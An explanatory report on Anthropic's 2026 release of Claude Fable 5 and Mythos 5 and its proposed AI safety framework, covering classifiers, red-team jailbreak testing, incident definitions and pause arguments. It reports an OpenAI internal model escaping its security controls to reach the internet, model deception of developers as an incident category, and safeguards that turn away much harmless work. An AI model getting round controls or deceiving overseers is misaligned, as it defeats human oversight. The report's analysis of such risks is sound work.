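# Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alongside its call for tougher AI rules

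## The two models and the days around their release

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. The next day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI policy, and alongside it the company issued two policy proposals, one of which would let governments block dangerous AI models. The pairing drew comment because Anthropic had judged models of this class too dangerous for general release two months earlier, and was now selling one to the public while asking governments to take the power to stop such sales.

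Anthropic's model release and policy proposals came on separate days, though some accounts merge them into a single announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported the release on the Tuesday, and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself*, dated the policy proposals to the Wednesday.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

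Anthropic announced the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale because of concerns about hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use to break into a system or crash it. It had found nearly all of them without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

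Because such a tool helps anyone who has it, Anthropic gave defenders a head start through a programme called Project Glasswing. It gave access to Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the work. Simon Willison, a software developer outside Anthropic who writes about AI, thought restricting access was reasonable in Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

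In April Anthropic wrote that it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted all its users to have models of that strength, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. The public release in June was therefore in line with its stated aim, but came surprisingly soon.

The release was surprising given what Anthropic had written a week earlier. On 2 June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the project was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, and reported that the first partners had found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. It also said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which Anthropic and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it called the model's safeguards "now robust enough for a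 general release".

Anthropic did not explain the change of wording, but most plausibly the two posts set different standards. In the 2 June post, Anthropic said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it shipped on 9 June were, by its own admission, strong but imprecise, and Fable 5 turns away a good deal of harmless work along with the harmful. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for research at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing reflected greater confidence in the guardrails, and that the company wanted the model out safely "as soon as we could". Her account fits this reading, though the 2 June statement was still an odd one to make a week before a launch.

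### One model, two products

"Mythos-class" is Anthropic's name for a tier of models above Opus, previously its top line. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both belong to this tier and are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), only their safeguards differ, which is why they have different names (*fabula* is Latin for "that which is told", and *mythos* is its Greek relative).

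Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview, chiefly the Glasswing partners. It also planned to give a small number of life-science researchers a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity ones still in place. The announcement calls this version Mythos 5 in some places and Fable 5 with safeguards removed in another, which suggests there is little difference between the products. Security organisations outside Glasswing would be able to apply for access later, but Penn gave no clear timeline in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

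Fable 5, the model the public uses, therefore still has the dangerous abilities, but separate software restricts access to them. The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is easy to misread as meaning that the abilities were removed. Anyone who gets past the software has something close to Mythos 5, so much of the later argument is about how well the software works.

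AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. Both models cost $10 per million tokens of input (what the customer sends) and $50 per million tokens of output (what the model writes back). Mythos Preview had cost $25 and $125, so the Glasswing partners now paid 60% less. For everyone else, Fable 5 cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, previously the strongest Claude model available to them. Subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, after which Anthropic planned to bill them separately for it until it had enough computing capacity.

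In Anthropic's launch material, the payments company Stripe, a customer, reported that Fable 5 took a day to make a change across a codebase of 50 million lines, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested the model independently and ranked it first on its general index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch. The firm ran the index with the safeguards on, so the score reflects the product people could buy rather than the model without safeguards. It ranked the model only 15th on a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined or admitted ignorance.

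### What happens to a flagged request

Requests to Fable 5 pass through classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. At launch, Anthropic described three areas the classifiers cover.

- Cybersecurity. The classifiers look for attempts to write exploits and also for the other parts of an attack, such as scouting a network or moving from one machine to the next.
- Biology and chemistry. Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, and Fable 5 diverts most requests on either subject.
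- Distillation, which means using a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

The biology block is broad because the same skill that helps to design a carrier for gene therapy could help to design a dangerous virus, and a classifier cannot easily tell from a question which one a person has in mind. Anthropic tested one such skill, predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, on unpublished candidates that a gene-therapy company had developed. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, though nobody had trained them for the task.

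When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice of the switch. *Behold Mythos!* explains that customers can also choose to have flagged requests refused outright. The switch is meant to limit a would-be attacker to the weaker model's help while still giving a student with an innocent question about enzymes a decent reply. A false alarm therefore does much less harm than a refusal would, so Anthropic could set the classifiers to trip easily. Another limit, on requests about building advanced AI, at first worked without any notice to the user, and Anthropic revised it after researchers protested.

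Anthropic says the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, which is good evidence that an ordinary customer will seldom notice them. But that average covers all users, most of whom never ask a chatbot about virology or network intrusion. The share must be far higher for a working biologist, whose questions are mostly on subjects the safeguards divert. The figure also does not show how accurate the safeguards are, because it counts harmful and harmless requests together.

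Anthropic published results from tests of how strong the safeguards are. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards are meant to stop, and a universal jailbreak lets the user carry on as if there were no safeguards. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of attempts. An external partner also sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them.

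The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic disclosed this in the launch announcement and said that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. Its stated goal was to make them slow and costly enough that it could spot them before anyone used them at scale.

Spotting them requires records, so under the last of the new terms Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic that reaches the models through other companies' services. Some attacks are spread over many requests that each look harmless, and they can be detected only from a log of the whole series. The company promised not to train models on the data, to log each time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Business customers with confidential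 material still disliked the policy. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reported that when Anthropic later released Fable 5.1, it offered these customers a system meant to give the same privacy as keeping no data.

### The first ten days of June

Much of the commentary on the release and the policy call draws on the many events that came just before them.

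- 1 June: Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares on a stock market. It had just raised $65 billion from investors at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*.
- 2 June: President Donald Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government review of advanced AI models. On the same day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing.
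- 4 June: Anthropic published a paper on recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put that point in the future, but disclosed that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase as of May. The paper also argued that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, on conditions.
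- 8 June: OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, disclosed that it too had recently filed for an IPO. It published a plan the same day, Altman and Pachocki (2026), *Built for broad benefit*, with three goals: an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth, and a personal AI of general ability for everyone on Earth. The plan also favoured an international body that could slow AI development when necessary.
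- 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 10 June: Amodei published the essay, and Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, on safety rules, and its Economic Policy Framework, on jobs and income.

Reporters noticed the stock-market filings immediately. InvestmentNews' *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent* (2026) called OpenAI's plan an implicit "investor pitch". Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026) mentioned Anthropic's talk of a pause alongside its preparations to go public.

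The executive order was the federal government's existing answer to the problem Anthropic raised on 10 June. It grew partly out of Mythos Preview. After the April announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street firms to an urgent meeting about the model, and plans for a new directive on AI and cybersecurity followed (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*). Trump called off the signing of an earlier version on 21 May, saying nothing should get in the way of the American lead over China, and then signed the final text without a ceremony.

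The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, with the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) deciding which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, agencies were to design a framework under which a developer could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". O'Brien described this as a month before public release, but the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which is earlier. If the framework had applied to Mythos Preview, officials could have seen the model before the Glasswing partners did.

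All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The 9 June release did not test the framework, because the agencies had until 1 August to design it. Anthropic described the rollout of Mythos 5 as a collaboration with the US government but gave no details of what the government had done.

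Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary approach but disliked the discretion it left to the NSA director. He told O'Brien that officials could "weaponize" the process against companies they were clashing with, and named Anthropic, which was then fighting the administration over a Pentagon contract. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government forced both new models offline, though it did so through export controls.

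Two days earlier, Amodei, the chief executive, had briefly expressed gratitude for the order in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, saying it moved "incrementally" towards a greater role for government. He then asked for much more, starting with mandatory tests for developers.

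## The rules Anthropic proposed

Before June 2026 Anthropic had mostly asked governments for transparency laws, which make AI companies publish how they test their models and report serious incidents. Amodei wrote in his essay that the company had stopped there because it did not yet understand the risks well enough. In 2023 and 2024 it already expected that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, or act on its own in ways that endangered the public, but it could not tell what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law at that stage could easily have created useless paperwork and missed the real risks. Amodei had seen the same problem in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for testing and protecting its models. If a company fixes its requirements in advance, he wrote, the ones that hardly matter are likely to take up 95%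 of the effort. Changing a law when that happens is much harder than rewriting a company's own policy.

Anthropic supported transparency laws as an interim measure until the dangers of AI became clearer. It reasoned that companies' disclosures would provide evidence of which dangers were real, and that lawmakers could then write narrow rules against them. It helped to pass SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York in 2025, and SB 315 in Illinois in early 2026.

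Amodei argued in June that it was time for narrow but binding rules. His main evidence was Mythos Preview, whose success at finding software flaws showed that an AI model could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. That is good evidence about hacking, but he also wanted rules on biological weapons and on AI systems that escape human control, where he wrote only that serious risks might follow soon. Hacking met his own standard of waiting until a danger has a definite shape, but the case for the other rules was still partly a forecast. He didn't want to wait longer because Congress can take several years to act, and he thought even the policymakers who were starting to move were at least a year behind the technology.

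Amodei modelled the proposed rules on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US air safety regulator. Powerful AI models, like aircraft, are useful products that can kill many people if they are badly designed or operated. They should therefore undergo technical tests and audits, and the government should block or reverse the release of any that fall short. An outside body, either a government agency or one of several private firms that the government authorises and inspects, would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Amodei wanted protections against political favouritism, and told ABC News that the government should be able to block unsafe technology "in a narrow way" (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*). He also expected to ask for more if AI systems came to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than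 aircraft.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that these ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that the tone differed from that of Trump's executive order eight days earlier, which had invited companies to cooperate, while Amodei wanted to require them to comply.

The essay also discusses jobs, a subject that Anthropic's Economic Policy Framework (2026) covers in more detail. The framework groups its proposals into three tiers by the US unemployment rate, which was then 4.3% (Fortune, 2026). At around 5%, the government would give more people investment accounts that could hold shares in AI companies, and would top up the pay of workers who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. At around 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and help people whose benefits had run out. Anthropic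 would also support rules at that point to slow the replacement of workers, as long as they applied to every firm. If unemployment passed its historical peaks, a large share of the workforce would need lasting income support, perhaps a basic income funded by new taxes, including taxes on AI use. Anthropic listed these last measures as candidates but said it was not ready to advocate any of them. Alongside Amodei's essay, the company promised $200 million for research on such policies and $150 million for a fellowship for people early in their careers.

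### Who would have to comply

The Advanced AI Framework turns the essay's safety section into provisions that a legislature could adapt. Anthropic (2026) wrote it mainly for the US federal government and said it was more confident about some parts than others.

The duties would fall on "covered developers", companies that develop AI models taking more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion arithmetic operations) to train. To be covered, a company must also either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would include a rich laboratory that has not yet sold anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as covered, and possibly Meta.

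The revenue figure matches California's SB 53, which puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Anthropic's earlier proposal for transparency rules gave around $100 million as an example cutoff. The June version would therefore leave out some mid-sized companies that might have been covered under the earlier figure, and people soon argued about who gains from that.

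The amount of computation used to train a model is a rough measure of how dangerous the model might be. Anthropic expected this measure to become less reliable, because better methods may let a developer train a dangerous model with less computation. The company therefore wanted a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, and suggested that a threshold based on what models can do might make sense later.

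The rules would focus on four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development. Anthropic included automated research because it could speed up or worsen the other three. It chose these risks because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse, and because it thought AI could plausibly cause that harm in the near term.

### What companies would publish

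Each covered developer would publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for the four risks and how it decides what to build and release. The framework would name the officer responsible for carrying it out. The developer would have to follow the framework and certify every year that it had, and could face fines if it materially misrepresented the facts.

A company would publish a system card, a technical report on the model, with a general release if the model was materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than anything the company had released before, or if it had materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar capability. The card would summarise the tests and their results, and explain how the model changed the company's view of the risks.

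Every six months the company would also publish a risk report on its models as a whole, including any internal-only models that were substantially riskier than those it sold. Anthropic proposed that an outsider should be able to follow most of the reasoning in the report and reach about the same view of the risk as someone with all the company's information. The company could redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it would have to state what kind of material it had removed.

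A company would have 15 days to tell the agency about a "critical safety incident". Anthropic's definition covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or maliciously alters them;
- one of the catastrophic risks comes about and does harm;
- the company loses control of a model and somebody dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

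California and New York law already required safety frameworks and system cards, as Anthropic acknowledged in the summary it posted with Amodei's essay. Anthropic presented the regular risk reports and the use of independent evaluators as the parts of its proposal that went beyond those laws.

### Independent evaluators

Within six months of the law's passing, each developer would have to engage at least one independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and system cards, have access to the company's most capable models, and be able to question the company. It would then publish a review of the latest risk report, stating whether it disagreed with the company's estimate of each risk. The company could require the evaluator to keep technical secrets, but generally could not stop it from publishing criticism, including criticism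 of the company's conduct during the review.

Anthropic admitted that no mature field of such evaluators existed yet. It wanted governments to help build one by setting standards and providing public money or a common industry fund, so that no evaluator depended on a single developer. It also worried that companies would pick the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, an agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, particularly when the stakes were high. Eventually, a government agency might take over the evaluations.

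Developers would have to protect their model weights and training systems against outside attackers and their own staff. They would also have to test those defences regularly and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses they had found and whether they had fixed them. Evaluators would need good security too if they handled models with the safeguards removed.

### Penalties and the power to block

Any version of the law would bar companies from knowingly making false statements about their tests or compliance. It would also let the agency seek fines against a company that skipped a required evaluation, published no safety framework or failed to report an incident. The fines would grow with repeated violations and the company's worldwide revenue. The law would also protect employees and contractors who reported concerns in good faith.

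Anthropic presented the power to block models more tentatively, as a set of "possible approaches" that lawmakers could combine. Under these, an agency would read the system cards, the risk reports and the evaluators' reviews, and look for any of four violations:

1. The company has not completed and published the required documents or evaluations.
2. The evaluator was not independent enough or not qualified.
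3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm in one of the four areas, even with the safeguards working.

If the agency found a violation, it could fine the company for deploying models without enough protection. It could also bar the company from deploying any more covered models until the violation was corrected. In extreme cases, it could make the company restrict models that people were already using.

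Anthropic suggested several ways to stop the agency from abusing this power. Lawmakers could require the agency to sue, so that a court would decide on the remedy. Temporary measures or a faster process could be used when a catastrophe was imminent. Lawmakers could also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike, and give companies a quick way to challenge its decisions.

Another suggested limit would greatly weaken the agency. Lawmakers could forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk and confine it to the listed violations. The agency could then do nothing about a model its experts were convinced was dangerous if the company and a properly qualified evaluator both rated the risk as low and the documents were in order. The limit would protect companies from an official with a grudge, but it would leave the most important judgement to the evaluator. It would also leave open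 how much risk counts as "significant", a term Anthropic did not define.

Anthropic also opposed preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Even then, it said, the federal law should displace state rules only on the particular tasks it took over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, leaving states free to regulate matters like child safety and consumer protection. A company that obeyed the federal law could still face claims under state law. The Next Web read this as a direct attack on the White House's effort to block state AI laws.

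A federal law as strong as the framework could still be weaker than state law in places. The National Law Review notes that California's SB 53 sets both 24-hour and 15-day deadlines for reporting incidents. Anthropic's proposal has only the 15-day deadline, and it would allow a federal law to take over reporting duties closely tied to safety testing. If Congress copied the proposal and used that option, California could lose its faster deadline.

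The second half of the framework aims to make society harder to attack, whatever tools an attacker uses. Governments would stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers, help utilities and hospitals fix insecure software, and require companies that produce synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Anthropic also wanted national cybersecurity agencies to have enough money to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as they do now. Governments and other industries would do most of this work.

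### Where the essay goes further than the framework

Near the end of his essay, Amodei listed "pre-release testing of models" among the ideas with common-sense appeal across the political spectrum. This and the comparison to aircraft suggest a system of prior approval, since an airline cannot fly a new type of airliner commercially until the FAA has certified the design. Reporters understood him that way. The Decoder wrote that models would have to pass technical inspections before release, and Quartz (2026) wrote that the government could "block or delay" deployments.

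Under the framework, a company would never have to wait for permission to release a model. It would publish a system card when it deployed the model, and the evaluator would review the latest six-monthly report, which might have come out months before. A finding of significant risk would give the agency grounds to act only if it concerned models "as deployed". The agency could then punish the company or restrict the model's use, but it could forbid the deployment only of "further" models, meaning those that come after the violation. It could therefore keep a new model off the market only if the company had already broken the rules in some other way, for instance by failing to get its last risk report reviewed.

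One way around this would be for the law to use "deploy" as Anthropic sometimes does, to include models that only its own staff use. An evaluator could then find that a model in internal use posed a significant risk, and the agency could step in before the model's public release. The framework does not settle whether the agency could do this.

The essay and the framework also differ on testing. Amodei wanted a qualified third party to test every model above the threshold. Under the framework, the company runs its own tests, and the outside evaluator examines "the relevant covered models" and gives a second opinion. The framework is less demanding on timing than Trump's voluntary order, under which companies can show the government a model before its release.

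Anthropic left room for stricter rules. It wrote that how to block models was open to much debate, and that governments could start with a lighter approach and change it as models improved. A legislature that liked the comparison with the FAA could add prior approval without contradicting the framework. But Amodei called the framework a "legislative proposal", and it is the better guide to what Anthropic asked lawmakers to enact in June. It would give governments strong powers to punish companies and hold up their later models, but the company would still decide whether to launch.

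### How the rules would have applied to Fable 5

This scenario assumes that the framework was already law on 9 June 2026, that the agency could use every option in it, and that the six months for engaging an evaluator had passed.

Anthropic would easily have met the financial condition, but nobody outside the company can check the one on computation. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models gives no figure for it, and *Behold Mythos!* lists the model's size, architecture and training methods among the details Anthropic did not disclose. The best available guess is for the earlier Mythos Preview, which AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt speculated took around 10^27 FLOP to train, 100 times the threshold, based on Anthropic's overall supply of computing power. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, quotes this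 figure but reports finding no reliable estimates for recent models. Even if training Fable 5 took only one-fiftieth of the computation Greenblatt guessed, it would still exceed the threshold, so the rules almost certainly would have applied.

The proposed framework would not have made that figure public, because it does not require companies to publish how much computation a model took. Evaluators would have to keep details such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential. A company's own safety framework would list its covered models, but readers could not check whether the list was complete.

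The framework would have required a system card for Fable 5, because it was more capable than any model Anthropic had put on general sale. On launch day, Anthropic published a card of more than 300 pages that covered both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The framework would not have required a card for Mythos 5 alone, or for Mythos Preview in April, because the duty applies only to general releases and Anthropic gave those models to selected organisations. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, would therefore have needed less documentation than Fable 5, although Anthropic would have had to cover it in the next risk report.

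The card's findings on biology would have interested a regulator most. Anthropic concluded that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours and access to the new model to design a way to protect rice against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists did better than all three teams with plant-disease specialists, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. Expert graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. With only six teams, this is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but it was the strongest warning sign from any single test of this ability.

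Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from new biological and chemical weapons as "low, but higher than for any previous model", but called the estimate very uncertain. It rated the risk from the model acting harmfully on its own as very low. Neither rating sounds like the "significant risk" that would let an agency act, so Anthropic's own assessment would have given a regulator no grounds to intervene. The UK AI Security Institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak would not have counted as a critical safety incident either, because nobody had stolen the model or come to harm.

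Anthropic would have met the six-month schedule for risk reports, with one in February and the next in August. But the February report was four months old when Fable 5 came out, and was written before Anthropic had announced any Mythos-class model. The system card updated the analysis and left a fuller discussion of the biological risk to the next report. By the time Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it had raised its estimate of the risk posed by models acting on their own from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

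Of the rules it proposed, Anthropic came closest to breaking the one on independent evaluation. On 8 May METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a review of the February report's section on automated research, which is only one of the four risks an evaluator would have had to address under the framework. METR and the UK institute also tested the new model, and Anthropic says on its *Policy* web page that it submits its systems to the British and American government testing bodies before release. Such tests are useful, but they are not a published judgment of the company's whole risk assessment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi (2026), noted that the August report had no commissioned outside review either. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, could have asked for one and had not.

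METR's verdict also shows how much would depend on the law's wording. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. But the framework lets the agency act on an evaluator's disagreement only if the evaluator has found a significant risk, and a weak argument for safety does not meet that condition. A regulator who shared METR's doubts would have had a stronger case for acting on the missing reviews of the other three risks. If it had done so before 9 June, it could have forbidden Anthropic to release Fable 5 until those reviews were complete.

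Under Anthropic's proposal, the launch would otherwise have gone ahead as it did, because nobody outside the company would have had to approve it. Anthropic itself judged that the safeguards were strong enough, and it would have made the same decision under the proposal. It promised to cooperate more closely with the US government on testing models before release only when it brought Fable 5 back, after the government's order had taken the model offline.

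## The case that releasing and asking for rules are consistent

Anthropic's public statements contain a defence of selling Fable 5 while asking for a law that could restrict such models. It rests on a collective-action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had held back together. Between February and November 2026 the company published the pieces of an argument with five premises:

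1. Other companies will build models of about the same strength whatever Anthropic does.
2. A company that stops alone falls behind them and loses its influence over how the industry behaves.
3. A rule that binds every company removes that penalty.
4. Mythos Preview supplied the evidence that lawmakers need to write such a rule precisely.
5. Until the rule exists, safeguards make it acceptable to release a model.

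If all five are true, Anthropic can release its models and lobby for the rule without contradicting itself.

### Why each company releases

The table below shows how competition can push two companies into releases that neither wants. The numbers are invented. Each company has a powerful model and decides whether to release it. Higher numbers are better, and company A's result comes first in each pair.

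| | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A releases** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by holding back too and 3 by releasing, because it then has the market to itself. If B releases, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by releasing. Releasing is one point better in either case, so A releases whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so each ends up with 1, although each would have had 2 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

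Each company would still gain a point by breaking a promise to hold back, so a promise does not solve the problem, but a fine can. If the fine for releasing is more than one point, releasing alone is worth less than 2 and releasing together is worth less than 0, so both companies hold back and both do better than before. The fines in Anthropic's framework could work this way if they were large enough, though they would apply to a dangerous model only after an assessment had found significant risk.

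In the same arithmetic, a company that cares about the harm its model might do will subtract that harm from the payoff of releasing it. If the harm takes away more than one point, the company should hold back even when its rival releases. The defence therefore works only for models whose expected harm is fairly small, and Anthropic relies on the safeguards to keep it small.

The companies do seem to prefer joint restraint, as the table assumes. When Amodei proposed an industry-wide slowdown in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* But the table is too simple in other ways. Real companies face this choice with every new model, so one may hold back in the hope that the others will do the same next time. They also choose how long to wait, and a short wait may do them little harm. No law required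 OpenAI to delay training its most powerful models in September, but it did so after an internal model got round its security controls and reached the internet, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

### A pause that needs several countries

Five days before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic used the same reasoning to explain why it would not stop on its own. Its paper *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, described three possible futures: AI progress might stall, it might keep speeding up while people still choose the direction of research, or AI systems might start to build their own successors while people only check the results. Favaro and Clark thought a stall was unlikely and worried that either of the other futures would leave governments little time to prepare.

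Their evidence came largely from inside the company. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The evidence that Claude can decide what to work on is weaker. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when its researchers had made an unhelpful choice, and a Claude model acting as judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of them. But in a separate set of cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the AI suggestion only about 20% of the time.

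Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of a pause, but only if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions and could each verify that the others had stopped. The agreement would also have to specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Verification is hard because a company can hide a training run more easily than a country can hide a missile silo, and because the equipment used for training has many ordinary uses. A laboratory that carried on in secret could take the lead while the others were paused.

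The two cited the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles as proof that rivals can verify such promises. But they added that such verification systems had taken decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called the idea "an extremely complex process of AI arms control".

Anthropic could have paused alone immediately, but Favaro and Clark argued that this "accomplishes much less", because it would mostly change which company was in front. They wrote that if a way to verify a joint pause existed, "we expect that we would" slow down or stop along with the others, which is weaker than a promise.

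*The Capitalist's Conscience*, a sympathetic newsletter essay, explains why Anthropic raised the prospect of AI building itself before it was possible. It argues that waiting for proof may be a terrible strategy, because by the time everyone agrees that AI can build itself, the institutions meant to govern it will be obsolete. This is a good reason to start work on verification early, but it gives less support to any particular rule, since nobody yet knows how AI will come to build itself.

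The conditions for a pause also show a gap in the case for a US law. Congress can bind OpenAI and Google but not a laboratory in China, so the dilemma in the table could return between countries. In his June essay, Amodei relied on America's lead, which he credited largely to export controls on advanced chips. He wanted to tighten those controls and have democracies agree on compatible safety rules, then draw in other countries by making membership of the group attractive. A lead lets American companies accept rules that slow them down a little. It would not last through a long halt, but the June framework did not ask for one.

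### What Anthropic promises to do alone

Anthropic had already rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy along these lines on 24 February. The first version, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

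Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the reason for the change. If one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

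Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter than its own plans. One row of the policy covers models that could help a team with expert backing make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons. For these models, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and recommend policies for spotting such threats early. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups are unlikely to get past their safeguards or steal their models. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to meeting that standard alone.

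In a post published with the policy, Anthropic (2026) judged that the old approach had partly worked. The approach had led the company to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act, but that mostly had not happened. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and such trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished.

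Some protections were also beyond any single company. Anthropic cited RAND, an American research institute, which had judged in a report that keeping model weights safe from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would likely require help from the national security community.

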